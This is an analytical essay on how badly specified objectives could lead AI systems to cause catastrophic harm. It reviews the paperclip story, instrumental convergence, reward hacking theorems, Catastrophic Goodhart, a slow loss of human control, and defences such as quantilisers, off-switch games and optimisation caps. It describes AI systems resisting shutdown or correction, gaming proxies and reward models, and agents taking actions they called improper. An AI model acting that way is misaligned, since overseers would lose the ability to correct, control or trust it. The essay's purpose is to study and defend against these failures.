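Human decision-makers can make the same mistakes as a program. Lum and Isaac note that police analysts often worked from the same skewed records and also produced unequal policing. A police chief who sent each day's patrol to the district with more recorded crime would end up with 111 records in one district and 10 in the other, even without a computer. Recruiters can share a prejudice, so separate human decisions are not necessarily independent.

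Still, people usually differ more than copies of one program do, and someone can ask a police chief to justify a decision. Lum and Isaac worry that software shifts responsibility away from officials and makes biased policing look scientific.

Software also has an advantage, because researchers can run it again. Bommasani and colleagues put 939 applicants through 495 of pymetrics' models to find out whether any applicant would be rejected by all of them. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But most people apply for only a few jobs, and in a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to cut the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, they would have needed only 10. No researcher could ask human recruiters to make nearly half a million decisions for such a test. The test was possible because pymetrics had agreed to give independent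 researchers access. By contrast, The Markup (2021) found few independent studies of predictive policing software because its makers had not released their raw data.

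## Could a badly chosen objective cause a catastrophe?

In most of the cases so far, people eventually noticed the harm and could change the system or switch it off. Some researchers fear that a much more capable system with a faulty objective could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm to a whole society that nobody could undo. Others have proved parts of this argument under particular conditions, and those conditions help show where the argument is strong or weak.

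### The argument and its premises

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener warned that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies at a pace that baffles their programmers. He imagined a machine that plans a war by the rules of a war game. If the rules for winning differ from what the country really wants, the machine could win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival (reproduced in the blog post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*). In January 1960, he also remarked in *Time* that people may act too slowly to keep effective control of their machines (included in *Norbert Wiener*, a collection of quotations).

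The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and is often linked to his paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). An AI tries to collect as many paperclips as possible, improves itself to collect more, and resists every attempt to divert it. According to Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, it turns "first all of Earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has given a general reason to expect such extremes. An optimiser will often push anything its objective ignores to an extreme value if doing so improves the score even slightly.

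The argument has four premises:

1. The objective leaves out something that people value.
2. The system can score higher by sacrificing what the objective leaves out.
3. The system is powerful enough to carry this trade very far.
4. Nobody corrects the objective or stops the system in time.

If all four are true, the system keeps sacrificing the omitted value until the damage is catastrophic. All four are assumptions in the paperclip story, so it illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it.

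The fourth premise needs the most defence, because people normally switch off a machine that is doing harm. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. For example, an AI built to collect paperclips has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not collect any afterwards. Extra money or computing power would help with almost any task. Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, an AI would not abandon a foolish goal just because it had become more intelligent.

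### What happens to an omitted value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows when omitting something from an objective leads to unlimited harm. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world and prefer more of each, but resources are limited. A robot receives an objective that counts only some of these attributes, and it keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

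A case with two goods shows what can happen. Suppose there are 10 units of resources to divide between amounts a and b of two necessities, so that a + b = 10, and people's true value is

true value = ln a + ln b

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as a quantity grows and falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero, so running out of either good is disastrous. The best split is 5 of each, which gives 2 × ln 5, or about 3.22. The table starts from a state in which a is scarce and shows what happens if the objective counts only a.

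| a (the objective) | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.91 |

The robot helps at first. Once a passes 5, each further gain does more harm than good, and once a passes 9, people are worse off than they were at the start. Between the fourth row and the last, the objective rises by only 1% while the true value falls sharply.

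Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which this must happen, whichever attributes the objective counts. First, for any level of value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, which is often true when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Second, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimisation eventually pushes the true value below any given level.

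The result depends heavily on the second condition. If b could never fall below 1, the true value in the example would never fall below 2.20. The result also depends on how badly people need the omitted good. If the true value were √a + √b, the best split would give 4.47, and losing b completely would still leave 3.16, a serious but limited loss of 29%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The feed's true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the feed ends up with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In this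 example, the feed is worse but still has some value.

### How good a proxy has to be

A designer might hope for a proxy that is simpler than the true goal but never misleading. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if it never ranks one policy above another when the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. Raising the score on such a proxy can never lower the true reward.

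Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the robot can only clean each room or leave it alone. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is then unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but the proxy never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

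Even the proxy that counts two rooms fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot can either toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads, or always clean the kitchen. Tossing the coin earns an average of 0.5 in both proxy and true reward. Cleaning the kitchen earns 0 in proxy reward but 1 in true reward, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If an agent can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when only policies that do nearly as well as possible are considered. When the agent has a finite list of policies to choose from, unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward always exist, which is why the two-room proxy worked before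 the coin toss.

The definition is very strict, because a single wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce either policy. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters if its reward undervalues that achievement. They caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also cite a proof by Turner and others that the best policies tend to seek power in most environments of a standard mathematical type, but add that nobody has rigorously shown that power-seeking makes slight misspecification potentially catastrophic.

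### Rare but enormous errors

Chatbot designers often try to limit the effects of a flawed reward by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting version, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that how well this penalty protects against a flawed reward depends on how common enormous errors are. They treat the reward as the true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as errors get larger, and *light-tailed* if it shrinks faster, as in a bell curve.

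Suppose the chance that the starting model produces an answer with an error above t is 1/t³. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion answers. If a new model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least about 10. The divergence is about 0.15, less than half that needed to raise the share of flattering answers from 50% to 90%. If the new model instead gives an answer with an error above a million once in every 1,000 answers, its average reward rises by at least about 1,000 and the divergence falls to 0.03. The reward can therefore grow without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero.

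If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, errors above 1,000 are so rare that giving such answers 1% of the time would mean a divergence of about 5,000, which the penalty would easily rule out. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

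"Catastrophic Goodhart", the failure with heavy tails, is a failure of training and need not be a disaster for anyone. The new model earns a huge reward but is no more useful than the starting model. The theorem also shows only that such models exist, and training might produce a different one.

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers roughly followed a bell curve, but its scores for random text were harder to classify. The researchers could not search every possible answer, so extreme errors might still exist.

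Even when errors have light tails, strong selection can fail if the error depends on the quality of the answer. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but makes large bell-shaped errors on ordinary ones. The highest scores will then go mostly to ordinary answers with large positive errors, so very strong selection brings average quality back to its level before selection. Kwa and colleagues think that some dependence between error and quality explains why over-optimisation made language models worse in earlier experiments.

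Limiting the range of the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can introduce a new misspecification. An agent that trades shares, for example, would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both received the lowest possible reward.

### A slower loss of control

A catastrophe might also develop without a single dominant machine. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a future in which many institutions use AI to pursue what they can measure. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) sets out the steps. Goals that are easy to measure are already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the difference. Governments and companies therefore give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they want, and let the systems make more and more decisions. The stand-ins eventually diverge from what people care about, but by then people can no longer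 take back control.

A police force might judge its software by the number of reported crimes. Preventing crime lowers that number, but so does making crimes harder to report. If the software also runs the complaints system and writes the reports that politicians read, few people will be able to tell which it is doing.

Clarke explains why people might fail to stop this even if some see it coming. A police chief who gives up the software may report more crime and lose the job. Companies that profit from such systems can lobby against regulation, as Facebook did when it spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019. Because the official measures keep improving, people will disagree about whether anything is wrong. Society may come to depend on the systems, and the systems may eventually resist being changed.

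Clarke compares this with the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Maori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British made the Maori better off at first. Britain later used manipulation, confiscation and war to take control. The comparison shows that a series of reasonable decisions can end in a permanent loss of power. It is weaker evidence of how likely AI is to cause such a loss, because the British already had interests of their own.

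In the discussion of his post, Christiano says his median expectation is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they fail, he expects the systems to pass obvious checks. For example, developers might train an AI to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. Those videos could still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the problem would involve facts too complicated for people to follow.

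Carl Shulman replied that such a halfway state would be unstable. People with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and reverse the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that an outright takeover could soon follow the slow stage, perhaps within about a year. Clarke notes that the slow story does not itself include human extinction, so its seriousness depends on how bad the resulting world would be, which Christiano's post leaves unclear.

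### Is a learned objective close enough?

The paperclip story begins with an objective that leaves out almost everything people value. The researcher Katja Grace objects that modern systems learn complicated concepts well from examples. A network trained on photographs of faces produces faces with noses, although nobody gave it a definition of a face. A system might learn human values in a similar way, with errors too small to matter.

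The example with two goods gives her some support. Suppose a learned objective includes both goods but weights a at 60% and b at 40%, instead of half each. The optimiser then chooses 6 of a and 4 of b, and the true value is 3.18, barely below the best possible 3.22. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, proxies with the wrong weights also did less harm than proxies that measured the wrong thing or only part of what mattered.

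Her critics reply that producing a typical face is different from finding the image that scores highest as a face. A generator produces images like those it learned from, but a search for the highest score can end in a strange pattern that no person would call a face, because it can find images that score well only through the scoring network's mistakes. An AI that searched for the highest-scoring future could exploit mistakes in its model of human values in the same way.

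Some defenders of the comparison answer that an AI could plan the way a generator makes images, by drawing from plans that are both realistic and good. This would avoid much of the risk of choosing plans that score well only because of the model's mistakes. But such a planner might do poorly at tasks that need an unfamiliar plan, including some that people most want advanced AI to do. The disagreement is therefore more about how machines will use what they learn about human values than about whether they can learn them.

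### Do trained systems pursue their objective?

Another objection is that training selects behaviour that scores well without making the score the system's own goal. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, accept this and explain why a trained system almost never fully satisfies its objective. A network of limited size may be unable to represent the best solution, its data are only a sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best settings. For example, a network that has seen insects mainly among leaves may associate insects with leaves and fail to recognise an insect on a different background.

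This weakens the paperclip story, because an AI trained to increase paperclip production might not care about paperclips and so would have no reason to convert the Earth into factories. But an AI trained on a perfect objective might not care about that objective either. Maier and colleagues therefore treat the gap between the objective and the trained system as a source of error in addition to misspecification. The gap also makes behaviour harder to predict. In the Hugging Face incident, agents continued an attack to satisfy a scoring rule that did not exist.

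A related objection is that language models already understand what people mean, so they will not carry out instructions in disastrously literal ways. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell retell the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. A current language model would know that Midas wanted to be rich and still be able to eat.

The usual reply is that an AI can understand what people want without being motivated to do it, just as a fraudster can understand what a victim wants and still cheat them. In the tests of coding agents, some models wrote that an action would be improper and then took it. The effect of clearer prompts in the chess test suggests that understanding still helps. The objection is a good answer to stories in which the AI takes words too literally, but it does not address cases in which training has rewarded something other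 than doing what people mean.

### Harm without unlimited optimisation

Several of the theorems describe what happens when optimisation continues forever, but no real system has unlimited time or energy. In the example with two goods, a robot that stopped when *a* reached 8 would leave people with a true value of 2.77, up from 2.20 at the start.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) derives a more modest result that does not need unlimited optimisation. In the paper's model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, but the evaluation measures only some of them. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on the true goal, and it generally puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities.

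Suppose the agent has 10 units of effort, two qualities matter equally, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 5 and 5, for a total quality of 4.47. If the evaluation measures only one quality and has as much influence on the agent as the true goal does, the agent spends 8 units on that quality and 2 on the other, for a total of 4.24, a loss of 5%. If the evaluation has 90% of the influence, the split is 9.9 and 0.1 and the total is 3.46, a loss of 23%. Limited effort therefore doesn't prevent the distortion, but neither loss resembles a catastrophe.

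Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because each interaction between tools also has to be checked. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check, counting the tools themselves, and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A team that can check five things per tool would cover 91% of them in the smaller system and 10% in the larger one. This assumes that each check needs separate work, but a single test of the finished product can cover many interactions, so coverage may fall more slowly in practice.

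They also conjecture that an agent above some level of ability would stop gaming its evaluation and start damaging it. If true, this would support the premise that nobody can correct the system in time, but they offer only a partial analysis and no proof.

### Choosing from the best few per cent

If the danger comes from extreme choices, a designer could build a system that avoids them. Skalse and colleagues list several alternatives to maximising a reward, including *quantilisers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the objective, and picks at random from the top few per cent.

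Suppose the collection contains 10,000 plans, one of which is disastrous but gets the highest score because of a flaw in the objective. A maximiser always chooses that plan. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% chooses among 100 plans, so it picks the disastrous one only 1% of the time. In general,

chance of disaster ≤ chance of disaster from an ordinary action / q

where q is the fraction the quantiliser picks from. Here that is 0.0001 / 0.01, or 1%. The limit holds whatever is wrong with the objective, so the designer doesn't have to find the flaw in advance.

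The risk adds up over many decisions. If a quantiliser made 100 independent choices of this kind, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. Picking from the top 10% would reduce that to about 10%, but the chosen plans would score lower on average. The method also needs a safe collection of ordinary actions to start from. If nobody has ever done a task, such a collection may not exist, or may contain no plan that works.

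### Changing the objective along the way

People can also correct an objective while the system is working. In the example with two goods, a is scarce at the start and an extra unit of it is worth far more than an extra unit of b, so people should tell the robot to increase a. They should stop it when an extra unit of either good is worth the same, at 5 each. If they check after every 2 units of change, a will be 3 at the first check and 5 at the second, when they can stop the robot. If they first check after 8 units, a will already be 9 and they will have gained nothing. After 8.9 units, they will be much worse off than when they began.

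Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that regular corrections of this kind lead to improvement if the robot works slowly compared with the people who check it, does not waste resources, and does not interfere when people change its objective. These conditions largely assume that the fourth premise of the argument is false. The theorem is therefore a good reason to keep systems correctable, but it does not apply to a system that is already too fast or that resists correction.

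*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a related guarantee for rewards that people correct with feedback. Under the conditions of its theorem, the policy that maximizes the corrected reward earns at least as much true reward as a chosen reference policy. This limits the harm to that of the reference policy, so someone has to know that the reference policy is acceptable.

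Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered a robot that leaves unchanged every attribute its objective omits, and so cannot sacrifice any of them. But it is hard to tell a robot to leave something alone if nobody has thought to list it. The rule can also block useful work. If a + b is fixed at 10 and the objective omits b, the robot cannot increase a, because that would lower b.

### Making the system uncertain

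Russell and others have proposed building systems that are unsure what people want and treat human reactions as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues studied this idea with a game about an off switch. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth -10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, but letting the owner decide is worth 7 if the owner always knows which case is true, because the owner blocks the harmful action. An uncertain robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

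That reason weakens if the owner makes mistakes, and the robot in this example does better by ignoring an owner who decides wrongly more than 30% of the time. The reason disappears if the robot becomes certain, since it then has nothing to learn from the owner.

The robot must also assign enough probability to the correct objective. Suppose it is certain that a matters but assigns only a 50% chance to b mattering too. The plan with the highest expected value is then 6.7 units of a and 3.3 of b, which has a true value of 3.10, close to the best possible. If it assigns b only a 1% chance of mattering, the plan leaves about 0.1 units of b and the true value falls to −0.02. Uncertainty therefore does very little to protect values the designers never considered, although it helps a great deal with those they suspected they might have left out.

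### The case for a cap

Maier and colleagues argue that there should be a limit on how strongly general-purpose AI systems are optimised. They reason that no formula fully captures what people want, and that no trained system fully satisfies its formula. They draw on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's finding that selecting strongly on an imperfect measure of a goal can do harm when huge errors in the measure are more common than huge values of the goal. Nobody can measure these errors without a formula for the goal itself, so nobody can say in advance how much optimisation would be harmful. Maier and colleagues add that highly capable agents would probably resist correction, which could make the harm irreversible.

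Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model. But nobody can tell whether either limit is strict enough without knowing where optimisation becomes harmful, and they give no method for choosing the margin. They also regard the harmful case as a plausible default, because errors can grow in every respect that the objective leaves out. The roughly bell-shaped scores that Kwa and colleagues measured point the other way, but they came from small reward models, not from powerful agents. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers dispute that capable agents will tend to seek power and resist correction.

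A cap also prevents whatever further optimisation would have achieved, which could include better medicines as well as better ways to game a test. Developers could keep more of the benefits by stopping when an independent measure of the goal begins to fall, instead of at a fixed point. But Pan and colleagues found in experiments that behaviour can change abruptly, so the system may already have done serious harm by the time the measure begins to fall.
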